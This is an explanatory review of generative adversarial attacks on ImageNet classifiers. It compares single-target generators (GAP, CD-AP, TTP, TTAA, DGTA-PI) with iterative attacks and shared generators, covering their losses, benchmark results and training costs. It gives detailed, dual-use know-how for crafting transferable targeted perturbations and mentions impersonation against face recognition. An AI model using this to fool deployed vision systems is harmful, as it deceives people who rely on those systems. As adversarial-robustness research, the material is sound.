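# Single-target and multi-target generative adversarial attacks: what one generator per class costs and what a shared generator gives up

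## Targeted attacks, transfer to unseen classifiers, and how success is measured

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model assigns it to the wrong class. The alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. Much of the research concerns image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes such as "sea lion" and "viaduct". Older methods compute each alteration separately, by repeated calculation on one image. A generative adversarial attack instead trains a neural network, the generator, which takes any image and outputs an alteration for it. A single-target generator pushes every image towards one fixed class, while a multi-target (or class-conditional) generator takes the desired class as a second input. Training single-target generators takes more computation when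 the attacker wants many classes, but the multi-target kind has tended to be weaker.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a report on a contest that Google Brain organised for the NIPS 2017 conference, distinguishes untargeted from targeted attacks. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance. If the attacker wants a panda classified as a dog, for example, "bear" counts as a failure.

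Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the classifier. An attacker who has its weights can calculate how each pixel affects the answer. The harder case, which matters here, is when the attacker can neither inspect the classifier nor send it test queries. The attacker then usually relies on transfer, which means computing an alteration that works against a different classifier they can inspect (the surrogate model) and relying on it to work against the unseen one (the victim model) too.

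In symbols, let x be the image, c the chosen class, and Fᵢ(x) the score that the victim gives to class i. The attacker needs a perturbation d such that

argmaxᵢ Fᵢ(x + d) = c, with |dⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. It is usually 16 on the 0 to 255 colour scale, and papers write it as 16 or 16/255. The attacker may change every colour value in the image by up to this amount, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 of them. Since the attacker has no access to F, they solve the problem for the surrogate and use the resulting d against F.

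### Why targeted attacks transfer worse

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, were the first to test whether the attacker's chosen label transfers to other networks, as well as the misclassification. They took five ImageNet networks and 100 images that all five classified correctly, assigned each image a target label far in meaning from its true one, and computed perturbations against one network at a time. Untargeted perturbations made the other networks misclassify between 61% and 95% of the images, depending on the pair. Targeted perturbations produced the chosen label on every image in the network they were computed against, but on only 0% to 4% of images in any other network, and making them larger did not raise that rate.

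Later work also found that untargeted attacks transfer better than targeted ones. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that untargeted attacks transferred far better, even though its test favoured targeted attacks by counting an attempt as a match if the chosen class appeared anywhere in the victim's top five. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran targeted and untargeted versions of a method that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image while it computes the perturbation. From ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, it succeeded on 90.8% of images without a target and on 15.1% with one, although the targeted version had 300 steps and the untargeted version 10. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) found a gap in a commercial system too, Google's Cloud Vision service.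 Their best attack removed the correct label from the service's answers for 51% of images and inserted the chosen one for 18%. According to *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), many papers have responded to the difficulty of targeted transfer by reporting only untargeted results.

Liu and colleagues offered a geometric reason. They took a photograph of an anemone fish and mapped the label that each of five networks gives to every point on a plane running through it. One axis of the plane follows the gradient of the VGG-16 network (the direction in which its error changes fastest), and the other is random. The region of correct answers has nearly the same outline for all five networks, so an image that crosses the outline for one usually crosses it for the rest. Outside that region the maps differ, and far from the original photograph even the three closely related ResNet networks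 give different labels. No map contains more than 21 of the 1,000 classes, so for almost any target the plane contains no image that a network would assign to that class. Across their test images, the gradients of different networks were also close to perpendicular. The maps fit the measurements well, but they cover only one photograph, so they suggest a reason more than they establish it.

*Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), a paper on speech recognition, proposes more generally that an attack transfers worse the more precise its target is. CIFAR-10, a small image benchmark, has ten labels and ImageNet has 1,000, while an attacker who wants a particular five-word English transcription is choosing among about 10²⁶ possibilities.

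Success also depends on which class is the target. In one test, Zhao and colleagues chose targets from progressively lower in the classifier's ranking of likely classes for the unaltered image. The success rate of their strongest attack fell from 83.8% for the second-ranked class to 52.8% for the last. They also let perturbations grow without limit and found visible features of the target class in them. From this they infer that targeted transfer depends on features that many models learn and that a person could recognise, whereas an untargeted attack can rely on brittle patterns that mean nothing to people.

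### One image at a time, or one network for all images

An iterative attack computes a new perturbation for each image. In the basic recipe that Kurakin and colleagues give, the attacker starts from x₀ = x and repeats

xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ − α · sign(∇J(xₙ, c))).

J is the loss, which falls as the surrogate gets closer to classifying the image as c. Its gradient ∇J measures how J changes with a small change in each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, so every value moves by the same small step α, and the clip operation pulls back any value that is more than ε from the original. The loop produces a perturbation for one image, and the attacker has to run it again for the next.

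For years researchers ran such loops for 20 steps or fewer, which is enough for untargeted attacks. Zhao and colleagues ran 300 steps and changed the loss. The standard loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the surrogate gives to c. Its slope with respect to the class's raw score z (the logit) is p − 1, which shrinks towards zero as the surrogate becomes confident in c. Their Logit attack uses −z instead, whose slope is always −1. When attacks made on ResNet-50 were tested on DenseNet-121, going from 20 steps to 300 raised the success rate from 26.9% to 42.6% with cross-entropy and from 29.3% to 72.5% with the logit loss. The shrinking slope is unlikely to be the whole explanation for this difference, because the update keeps only the gradient's sign.

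Most of that success disappears with a different surrogate. In *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) ran the Logit attack with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. It succeeded in 99.6% of attempts against Inception-v3 itself and in 1.7% against ResNet-152.

The usual explanation is overfitting. The loop uses one image and one classifier, and it keeps any pixel change that raises the score of c, including changes that exploit quirks of that classifier's weights that other networks don't share. Some of the best evidence for this comes from attempts to fix the problem. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes methods that randomly resize, pad or shift the image before each gradient calculation, so that the perturbation cannot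 depend on one arrangement of pixels. Zhao and colleagues found that random resizing and padding alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while adding momentum, which only steadies the direction of the steps, made little difference.

In a generative attack, the attacker optimises the weights of a generator network instead of optimising each image separately. The attacker adjusts those weights over many training images until the generator's outputs push the surrogate towards the chosen class, then runs the generator on new images with no further optimisation. As Kurakin and colleagues pointed out, the training takes extra time but is done only once. Because the same weights must serve every image, a perturbation that works on only one image contributes little to the training objective, so the generator should learn a pattern tied to the class.

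Yang and colleagues took the perturbations alone, without the photographs, stretched them to the full range of pixel values and fed them to classifiers that had not been used in training. The mean confidence in the target class was 0.46 for DenseNet, 0.44 for Inception-v4 and 0.35 for ResNet-152. Perturbations from an iterative attack with momentum scored below 0.01. That attack is one of the weaker ones, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the generator's advantage, but it is still striking that unseen classifiers had this much confidence in the target class from the noise alone.

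Generators still overfit to their surrogate. The same generator succeeded in 93.4% of attempts against its surrogate, Inception-v3, but in 41.6% against ResNet-152, because its gradients all came from one classifier, however many images it trained on. Generators' lead over iterative attacks also varies. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) reports 47.07% from VGG-19 to ResNet-50 for a single-target generator, nearly nine times the rate of the best image-by-image attack in its comparison. When Zhao and colleagues compared their 300-step Logit attack with the same type of generator, using ResNet-50 as surrogate and DenseNet-121 as victim, the Logit attack reached 75.9% and the generator 79.6%. Iterative attacks transfer well from ResNet-50 but poorly from Inception-v3. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the Logit attack reached only 2.9% from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50. They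 suggest that the skip connections in ResNet and DenseNet, which carry signals past some layers, make perturbations easier to transfer.

### The eight-class protocol and the transfer average

Results depend so heavily on the pair of models that attacks need to be compared on a fixed set of models. Work on multi-target generators mostly uses the same test. Yang and colleagues used it, and Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) adopted it in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* to keep their figures comparable.

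The images are the 1,000 that the organisers of the NIPS (now NeurIPS) 2017 contest gave participants for development. Kurakin and colleagues collected pictures that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with an ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. The attacker pushes each image towards each of eight ImageNet classes, taken from an earlier paper on universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a classifier on many images. This gives 8,000 attempts for each pair of surrogate and victim. The targeted success rate is the share of those attempts in which the victim's top prediction is the chosen class, so 1.7% means about 136 successes.

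Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 take turns as the surrogate. The usual pool of ordinarily trained models contains those two together with Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and a DenseNet (version 121 or 201, depending on the paper). Whichever model serves as surrogate drops out of the pool of victims, and six remain. The transfer average is the plain mean of their six success rates. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, the figures from Yang and colleagues are these:

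| Model under attack | Logit attack (%) | Class-conditional generator of Yang and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 5.6 | 66.9 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 6.5 | 66.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 1.7 | 41.6 |
| DenseNet-201 | 3.0 | 46.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.8 | 40.0 |
| VGG-16 | 1.5 | 45.0 |
| **Transfer average** | **3.2** | **51.1** |
| Inception-v3 (surrogate, left out) | 99.6 | 93.4 |

The Logit attack averages 3.2% over the six victims (19.1 / 6). Including the surrogate would raise that average to 17.0% (118.7 / 7), more than five times as high, although no unseen classifier would be any easier to attack. The generator's average would rise only from 51.1% to 57.1%, so its lead over the Logit attack would shrink from sixteenfold to little more than threefold. The average also hides differences among the victims, since the generator does best on the two whose design most resembles the surrogate's.

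Papers in this field usually write a difference in percentage points as a plain percentage, which can mislead a newcomer. For example, Yang and colleagues report beating an earlier single-target method by 6.0%, meaning 51.1% against 45.1%. The "fooling rate" can also mislead, because its denominator varies. Gu and colleagues define it as a share of the examples that already fooled the surrogate, which gives a higher figure than a share of all attempts whenever the attack sometimes fails against the surrogate.

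### Who needs many target classes

Measuring a classifier's robustness to targeted attacks requires testing every target class, because a classifier may resist being pushed towards eight classes and be fooled easily on a ninth. For 1,000 images, testing each of the 999 wrong labels takes 999,000 perturbations. Yang and colleagues also warn that inefficient targeted attacks can lead to an overestimate of robustness, because a low success rate may reflect a weak attack rather than a robust classifier. The NIPS contest came closer to a full audit than the eight-class protocol does, since it gave each image its own target from the whole range of classes. On that test, the Logit attack transferred from Inception-v3 to ResNet-152 in 1.2% of cases.

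An attacker with a specific goal may need to target only one class. Impersonation is the clearest case, because the intruder needs a face-recognition system to return one particular person's identity. In one of their face-recognition tests, Yang and colleagues used a single target identity and 1,000 photographs of other people.

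## How a generator is trained for one target class

A single-target generator learns which class to aim at from its training loss alone, so an attacker who wants a second class must train a second generator. Gu and colleagues call this "unconditional" generation. The main methods, published between 2017 and 2023, share the same basic training step and differ mostly in the loss.

### One training step

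The attacker needs a surrogate f, whose weights never change, a generator G, whose weights θ start at random values, and a large collection of images. To train for class c, the attacker repeats five operations:

1. Draw a batch of images x.
2. Run the generator on them to get G(x), which has the same size as x.
3. Force the result to stay within the perturbation budget ε of x, which gives the perturbed image x′.
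4. Run the surrogate on x′ and compute the loss J, which is low when the surrogate's output looks right for class c.
5. Work out how J depends on θ, and change θ slightly in the direction that lowers J.

In symbols, the last operation is

θ ← θ − η ∇J(f(x′), c),

where η sets the size of the change and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. As in an iterative attack, the gradient passes back through the surrogate to the pixels, but here it continues into the generator's weights. After training, the attacker can discard the surrogate.

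Papers often call the surrogate the "discriminator". The term comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a second network learns to tell real images from generated ones while the generator learns to fool it. The name is misleading for most of the attacks below, because the surrogate is an ordinary classifier that is not trained during the attack.

There are two common ways to enforce the budget ε. One treats G(x) as a perturbation and multiplies all of it by min(1, ε / m), where m is the largest change it contains. The other treats G(x) as a complete image and clips each value into the range from x − ε to x + ε. Suppose the generator's output would change one pixel by 32 and another by 10, and the budget is 16. Scaling reduces the changes to 16 and 5, while clipping gives 16 and 10. Clipping reduces only the changes that exceed the budget, so more of the image can change by the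 full amount.

### GAP and CD-AP: training on the class label

*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) sets out this approach, now known as GAP. An earlier network by Shumeet Baluja and Ian Fischer also produced targeted adversarial images, but without a fixed limit on the size of the change. GAP's generator uses an architecture from work on changing the style of images. It shrinks the image, processes it in a series of residual blocks (groups of layers whose input is added back to their output) and enlarges it again. Later single-target methods mostly kept this design.

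The GAP loss for a target class is the logarithm of the cross-entropy:

J = log(−log p),

where p is the probability that the surrogate gives to c. The only reason that Poursaeed and colleagues offer for the logarithm, and they offer it for the untargeted version, is that it gave good results. One of its effects is easy to work out for a single image. The extra logarithm divides the fading slope of ordinary cross-entropy, p − 1, by −log p, and the result approaches −1 as the surrogate becomes confident. At p = 0.99 the slope is about −0.995 instead of −0.01. GAP's loss therefore keeps pushing on images it has already won, much as the later Logit attack does.

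Poursaeed and colleagues trained generators for ten randomly chosen classes, with a perturbation budget of 10 and Inception-v3 as both surrogate and victim. The average success rate on the ImageNet validation set was 89.1%, and each perturbation took 0.28 milliseconds to generate. A version that produces one fixed pattern for all images averaged 52.0%. For the class "knot", the fixed pattern succeeded on 63.6% of images, and the generator that adapts to each image succeeded on 95.0%. Much of what pushes an image towards a class is therefore the same for every image, but adapting the perturbation to each image helps a great deal. None of these figures measures targeted transfer, since the paper's transfer tests covered only untargeted patterns.

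Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, kept the architecture and changed the loss. Their method goes by CD-AP or CDA in later papers. They argued that a loss computed only from the perturbed image ignores how the surrogate responded to the original. Their "relativistic" loss subtracts the original image's scores before computing the cross-entropy. For an untargeted attack on an image of class y, the generator maximises

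−log [softmax(f(x′) − f(x))]ᵧ,

where the softmax function turns scores into probabilities.

The main benefit of the relativistic loss is a stronger gradient. Early in training, x′ is almost identical to x, so the differences between their scores are close to zero and the softmax of those differences gives each of the 1,000 classes a probability of about 0.001. The slope with respect to the score of y is then about −0.999. With ordinary cross-entropy, the slope is only −0.01 if the surrogate gives the original image's class a probability of 0.99. In a test with ResNet-152 as surrogate and paintings as training images, the relativistic loss raised the untargeted fooling rate from 79.2% to 87.0% on VGG-16 and from 66.5% to 75.2% on DenseNet-121.

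It is less clear what the idea does for targeted attacks. The paper gives a separate targeted loss, the sum of two cross-entropies:

J = −log p_c(x′) − log p_y(x).

The second term depends only on the original image and the frozen surrogate, so its gradient with respect to θ is zero and it does not affect training. As printed, targeted CD-AP is therefore ordinary cross-entropy training. However, *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* describes the CD-AP generators in its comparison as using relativistic cross-entropy, so the code may have differed from the formula.

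CD-AP also showed that the choice of training images matters little. With Inception-v3 as surrogate and a budget of 16, an untargeted generator trained only on paintings fooled Inception-v4 on 99.7% of ImageNet-style photographs, compared with 99.1% for one trained on ImageNet.

### TTP: matching real images of the target class

*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* introduced TTP (Transferable Targeted Perturbations) in 2021. The paper attributes the weak transfer of earlier generators to their cross-entropy loss. This loss trains the generator to push an image across the surrogate's boundary around class c, but that boundary lies elsewhere in other classifiers. TTP instead trains the generator so that the surrogate responds to perturbed images as it does to real photographs of the target class.

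TTP trains the generator to reproduce all the probabilities a classifier gives for real images of c, including those for other classes. For a real French bulldog, for example, the classifier may also give some probability to other breeds. Cross-entropy would push the probabilities of all classes except c towards zero.

The loss has three parts. Each training step draws N ordinary images and N photographs tᵢ of the target class. It also makes an altered copy of each ordinary image by rotating, cropping, flipping or recolouring it. The generator perturbs both the image and its copy, each within the budget. Let pᵢ be the surrogate's output probabilities for the perturbed image x′ᵢ, p̃ᵢ those for the perturbed copy x̃′ᵢ, and qᵢ those for the photograph tᵢ. TTP compares them with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

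KL(p ‖ q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ).

This is large when p gives substantial probability to a class that q almost rules out. Because it treats its two arguments differently, TTP adds both directions:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ [KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ) + KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ)]

L_aug = (1/N) Σᵢ [KL(p̃ᵢ ‖ qᵢ) + KL(qᵢ ‖ p̃ᵢ)]

The second line repeats the first for the altered copies, which favours patterns that survive a change of angle or colour. The third part concerns how similar images are to one another. TTP computes two tables of cosine similarities between the surrogate's outputs:

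Aᵢⱼ = cos(f(x′ᵢ), f(x̃′ⱼ)) and Bᵢⱼ = cos(f(tᵢ), f(tⱼ)).

A softmax over each row turns these into probabilities Āᵢⱼ and B̄ᵢⱼ, and the loss compares them, again in both directions:

L_sim = Σᵢⱼ [B̄ᵢⱼ log(B̄ᵢⱼ / Āᵢⱼ) + Āᵢⱼ log(Āᵢⱼ / B̄ᵢⱼ)].

The aim is for perturbed images to resemble one another in the same way that real photographs of the class do. The full loss is the plain sum

J = L + L_aug + L_sim.

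The name "distribution matching" slightly overstates what the first two parts do, because the formula pairs each perturbed image with one randomly drawn photograph. That photograph changes from step to step, so the generator does best by aiming for roughly the average response to the class. Only L_sim deals with how the photographs vary around that average.

TTP also blurs the generator's output slightly before clipping it, to discourage fine-grained noise.

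### How much TTP improved transfer

The main experiment used ten target classes, including "grey owl", "fire truck" and "parachute", with a separate generator for each. Every generator trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with another 1,300 photographs of its target class. The researchers then ran it on the 49,950 validation images from the other 999 classes, with a budget of 16. Each success rate therefore rests on 499,500 attempts. These are the results against WideResNet-50-2, a wider relative of ResNet-50:

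| Surrogate | Best iterative attack tested (%) | GAP (%) | CD-AP (%) | TTP (%) | TTP with four surrogates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.01 | 7.78 | 8.35 | 32.63 | 48.03 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.50 | 34.79 | 46.01 | 56.80 | 81.85 |
| ResNet-50 | 15.10 | 61.82 | 69.27 | 78.25 | 92.63 |

With VGG-19 as the surrogate, all three generators succeed against it on between 98.2% and 98.5% of attempts, so TTP's advantage is entirely in transfer to other models. This fits the diagnosis that the older losses relied too much on one classifier's decision boundaries.

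The paper's headline result is TTP's rate of 32.63% from VGG-19 to WideResNet, about four times that of CD-AP. TTP's gains from DenseNet-121 (11 points) and ResNet-50 (9 points) are solid but far from fourfold. The last column gives the results of training TTP against four networks from the same family at once, such as four sizes of VGG. With the DenseNet and ResNet families, the extra surrogates added 25 and 14 points, more than the change of loss from CD-AP to TTP had. With VGG they added 15 points, less than the 24 from the change of loss. The researchers suggest that related networks recognise a class by different clues. Their generator for "snowmobile" drew mostly the vehicle's blades when it trained against DenseNet-121, and background pine trees when it trained against DenseNet-169.

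Ten classes is a small sample, so the researchers also divided ImageNet into 100 groups of ten classes and picked one target at random from each. From ResNet-50 to WideResNet, TTP scored 74.61% on these 100 targets, CD-AP 51.23% and GAP 49.65%. TTP's score was less than 4 points lower than in the ten-class test, while CD-AP's was 18 points lower and GAP's 12. The 100-target test is better evidence for the new loss function than the headline figure because it covers more classes and uses a surrogate that is fairer to the older methods.

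An ablation of TTP adds its components one at a time to measure the effect of each. The surrogate was a ResNet-50, and the victim was a VGG-16 whose training on stylised images makes it harder to attack. Distribution matching alone achieved more than double the success rates of GAP and CD-AP. Adding the altered copies produced another large gain, and adding the similarity term produced a smaller one. The full method did better after one epoch than the older methods did after 20.

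The altered copies help some classes far more than others. Against an ordinary VGG-16, they raised the average rate over the ten targets from 63.5% to 78.8%. The rate for "hippopotamus" rose from 43.9% to 94.9%, while the rate for "grey owl" stayed at about 57%.

Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them, still stopped the attack almost completely. TTP succeeded on 0.56% of attempts against the most resistant adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the comparison, whose accuracy on ordinary photographs was only about 4 points below normal.

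### TTAA and DGTA-PI: more information about the class

TTP uses only the surrogate's final output. In *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced TTAA (Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack), which matches both the final output and the middle-layer features. They reasoned that the final layer is closely tied to the class but transfers poorly to other networks, while middle layers respond more similarly across networks but carry less information about the class.

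For the final layer, it uses the same two-way KL divergence as TTP. For a middle layer, it adds a small network D, which looks at the surrogate's activations r and estimates the probability that they came from a real photograph of the target class. The losses are

J = L + [−log D(r′)] for the generator, and

J_D = −log(1 − D(r′)) − log D(r_t) for D,

where r′ comes from a perturbed image and r_t from a real photograph. The two networks train against each other, so here the word "discriminator" fits. (One formula in the paper swaps the terms of J_D, but the accompanying algorithm has them right.) TTAA also deletes random squares of the perturbation during training, so that the generator cannot concentrate its effort in one part of the image.

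Wang and colleagues tested three target classes, using 1,300 training photographs of each and 10,000 test images. When the generators were trained against VGG-19 and tested on DenseNet-121, TTAA succeeded on 95.13% of images and TTP on 41.24%. With ResNet-50 in place of VGG-19, TTAA succeeded on 90.49% and TTP on 78.64%.

These results call for some caution. The three classes are all animals (two birds and a dog). The researchers also chose the middle layer using success rates on the victim models, which an attacker without access to those models could not measure. When paintings replaced the ImageNet photographs as ordinary training images, TTAA's 95.13% success rate fell to 39.12%, slightly below TTP's 42.54%. TTAA beat TTP in the other 17 pairs of models in the paintings test, so it seems to help, but usually by much less than its best result suggests.

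Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Generative Targeted Attacks with Pattern Injection*, kept TTP's three-part loss and changed the generator. Their method, DGTA-PI, makes two additions. The first addresses the fact that an ordinary generator applies the same weights to every image. In DGTA-PI, a convolution layer (one that slides small filters across the image) uses the filter

W + α₁W₁ + … + α_K W_K.

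W and the K extra filters are fixed after training, but the network computes the mixing weights α from each input image. Performance levelled off at about four extra filters.

The second addition feeds information about the target class directly into the generator. During training, the network extracts two sets of numbers, γ and β, from photographs of the target class. It then applies them to its internal activations X:

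γ · (X − μ) / σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of X. Researchers who transfer the style of one picture to another use almost the same operation. The network keeps a running average of γ and β for use after training, so the attacker needs no target photographs when attacking.

Feng and colleagues support this with a theoretical argument. For a simple classifier that separates two Gaussian clusters, they derive the best small perturbation for moving a point from one cluster to the other. It contains a term that rescales the point to the target cluster's spread and shifts it to the target's mean, which has the same form as the formula above. This explains why the operation is sensible to build in. They also say it guarantees the method's effectiveness, but a two-class problem with a linear boundary guarantees little about deep networks with 1,000 classes.

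On the eight-class protocol with ResNet-152 as surrogate, DGTA-PI had a transfer average of 65.4%, against 60.1% for TTP. On TTP's ten classes and the full validation set, Feng and colleagues found that DGTA-PI led by an average of only 2.02 points across three victim models. Using a more elaborate generator with TTP's loss thus improved transfer much less than TTP's change of loss had.

### The need for images of the target class

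GAP and CD-AP need only the target class's position in the surrogate's list of labels. TTP, TTAA and DGTA-PI also need photographs of that class. TTP and TTAA used 1,300, about as many as ImageNet's training set has for any class.

*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* describes its method, TTP, as independent of labels, which is true of the ordinary training images and the surrogate's training data. In one experiment, the surrogate had learned from unlabelled images with a method called MoCo, and TTP still transferred better than GAP and CD-AP did with a labelled surrogate. Distribution matching therefore removes the need for a surrogate trained to recognise the target class, but someone still has to gather photographs that all show the target, which amounts to labelling them.

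The target-class photographs also matter more than the other training images. When TTP's generator was trained on paintings instead of ImageNet photographs, with real photographs only for the target class, its success rate when transferring from ResNet-50 to WideResNet fell only from 78.25% to 75.92%. When Feng and colleagues increased the number of target photographs from 50 to 1,000, DGTA-PI's success rate rose throughout. The rates they plotted appear to lie between about 55% and 70%, which suggests that 50 photographs already give most of the benefit. That would matter to an attacker who wants to impersonate a particular person and has only a few pictures.

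Researchers can easily find the photographs for ImageNet classes, but this requirement may be an obstacle outside such benchmarks. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) lists the need for large amounts of training data and the time it takes to retrain for each label as the main limits on generative attacks.

### Why fixing the class may help

A generator with one target can use all of its weights to learn one family of patterns and how to fit them to different photographs. It doesn't have to process a class input or store patterns for other classes, which might interfere with each other. GAP's fixed pattern alone made the classifier assign about half of all images to the chosen class, which suggests that what the generator has to learn is fairly compact.

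A single-target generator is trained only on one class. With 50,000 images and 20 epochs, a TTP generator makes a million attempts at its target, not counting those on altered copies of the images. On the same schedule, a shared generator that drew its targets evenly would make 125,000 attempts per class with eight classes and 1,000 with a thousand. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Any Target Can be Offense* that success rates fall considerably as a generator takes on more classes.

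None of the experiments above tests this explanation directly, because each compares single-target generators with one another or with iterative attacks. A plausible argument against the explanation is that some of what a generator learns, such as which parts of a photograph are easiest to overwrite, is probably useful for any target. A shared generator could learn this once from all of its classes.

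## What it costs to train one generator per class

The usual argument for a shared generator is that using a separate one for each target class takes too much computation. Sun and colleagues cite "considerable computational costs and inefficiency", and Yang and colleagues conclude that the approach does not scale to hundreds of classes. The amount of computation depends on how long each generator trains, how many classes the attacker wants to target and how many images the attacker will perturb.

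### A cost model

Let T be the cost of training a generator, S the storage it takes up and r the time it needs to perturb one image. A subscript gives the number of classes the generator serves, so T₁ is the training cost of a single-target generator. An attacker who wants C classes can train C single-target generators, split the classes into groups of k and train one generator per group, or train one generator for everything:

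| | C single-target generators | C/k generators with k classes each | One shared generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | C · T₁ | (C/k) · Tₖ | T_C |
| Storage | C · S₁ | (C/k) · Sₖ | S_C |
| Running time per image | r | r | r |

The running time is about the same in all three columns because each image passes through one generator once. Training time and storage for single-target generators grow in proportion to C. Grouping divides both by k, provided that a generator for k classes needs no more training time or storage than a generator for one. The shared generator's column has no factor of C, but T_C may still grow with the number of classes. If a shared generator needs as much training on each class as a single-target generator does, then T_C = C · T₁ and sharing saves no training time.

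An iterative attack needs no training or storage, but it takes a much longer time, a, for each image. Suppose the attacker perturbs N images towards each of C classes. The total time is then

- C · (T₁ + N · r) with single-target generators,
- T_C + C · N · r with a shared generator,
- C · N · a with an iterative attack.

Single-target generators are faster than the iterative attack once N, the number of images per class, exceeds T₁ / (a − r). This threshold does not depend on C, so the attacker needs that many images for every class, however many classes there are. A shared generator is faster than the iterative attack once the total number of perturbations across all classes exceeds T_C / (a − r).

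### Time per image

Yang and colleagues report that, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, a generator takes about 15 milliseconds per image and the 300-step Logit attack takes about 3,900. With ResNet-152, the times are about 10 and 5,550 milliseconds. At the Inception-v3 speeds, producing the 8,000 perturbations of the eight-class protocol takes about two minutes by generator and almost nine hours by the Logit attack.

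The Logit attack takes 13 milliseconds per step on Inception-v3 and 18.5 on ResNet-152. Each step runs one forward pass through the surrogate to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The times listed for attacks with 10 and 20 steps are exact multiples of these, so the researchers probably timed one step and multiplied. The generator's times of 15 and 10 milliseconds probably differ because of image size. TTP's published training script, *train.py*, uses images 299 pixels wide for Inception-v3 and 224 pixels wide for other networks.

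### How many images repay the training

Yang and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both trained on the full ImageNet training set, which has about 1.28 million images, but neither paper gives a number of epochs. Assume ten. If each image goes forward and backward through the surrogate once per epoch, training takes 12.8 million passes. A 300-step attack uses that many on about 43,000 images. At 13 milliseconds per pass, the totals are:

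| Generators trained for ten epochs | Surrogate passes | Images a 300-step attack could perturb with the same passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 million | 43,000 | 46 hours |
| 8 | 102.4 million | 341,000 | 15 days |
| 1,000 | 12.8 billion | 42.7 million | 5.3 years |

The eight-class protocol is far too small for training generators to save computation over the Logit attack. The Logit attack needs 2.4 million passes for the whole test, while training eight single-target generators takes 43 times as many and training one shared generator takes five times as many.

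A full audit of 1,000 images against all 999 wrong labels is a better case for generators. The Logit attack would need about 300 million passes, or 45 days. A shared generator would need 46 hours to train for the same ten epochs and about four hours to produce the perturbations. A thousand single-target generators would need more than five years, much longer than the iterative attack, although generators are meant to be faster.

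Counting only surrogate passes understates training time, because the generator also has to run forward and backward. Its forward pass takes 15 milliseconds in Yang and colleagues' timings, and a backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward one. With both included, each training image would take about 58 milliseconds instead of 13, and the break-even point would rise from 43,000 images to about 190,000. This correction is rough, because processing images in batches would speed up both kinds of attack.

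The calculation also treats every perturbation as equally useful, which favours the iterative attack. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, the Logit attack's average transfer success rate is 3.2%, compared with 45.1% for CD-AP's single-target generators. An attacker who only wants a certain number of successes, from any images, would make up for the 12.8 million passes after about 3,000 images. The generators' advantage can almost disappear with a surrogate such as ResNet-50, from which iterative attacks transfer well.

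### What researchers actually spent

Some single-target methods use less training than ten epochs on all of ImageNet. TTP's generators trained for 20 epochs on 50,000 images. *train.py* passes three perturbed versions of each image through the surrogate: one made from the original, one from a rotated copy and one from a copy altered in other ways. That makes 3 million passes per class, not counting those for photographs of the target class. A 300-step attack would use the same number on 10,000 images. Eight TTP generators would take 24 million passes, and a thousand would take 3 billion.

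DGTA-PI could require much more computation. Its training algorithm perturbs each image and one altered copy, so ten epochs on the full training set would take 25.6 million passes per class. Ten epochs is again an assumption, since neither the paper nor its supplement states the number.

In *Perturbation Towards Easy Samples Improves Targeted Adversarial Transferability*, Gao, Qi and colleagues (2023) timed the training of TTP generators for ten classes on one NVIDIA RTX A5000 graphics card, using 13,000 images for 30 epochs. The ten generators took between 95,340 and 132,224 seconds in total, depending on the surrogate, or roughly three to four hours each. At that rate, a thousand generators would take between 110 and 153 days on one card. Each generator processes about 2.6 times as many images under TTP's original schedule, which would raise the total to between nine and thirteen months.

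This is expensive, but the generators can be trained in parallel, so a laboratory with 100 such cards could train all of them in three or four days. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* used 300 generators to compare TTP, GAP and CD-AP on 100 target classes.

An attacker could also greatly reduce the total compute by training each generator for less time. In its ablation, TTP already beat the older methods after one epoch, which takes 150,000 passes. Training a thousand generators for one epoch each would take 150 million passes, half of what the Logit attack needs for the full audit. These generators would be weaker than fully trained TTP generators, and the ablation covered only one pair of models.

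Training on fewer images might also save time. Yang and colleagues trained their generator on 82,000 images from MS-COCO, an object detection dataset, instead of 1.2 million from ImageNet, and its mean success rate on three victim models fell from 78.3% to 68.6%. Some of that drop may come from the different content of the images, so having fewer of them probably accounts for less than the full 9.7 points.

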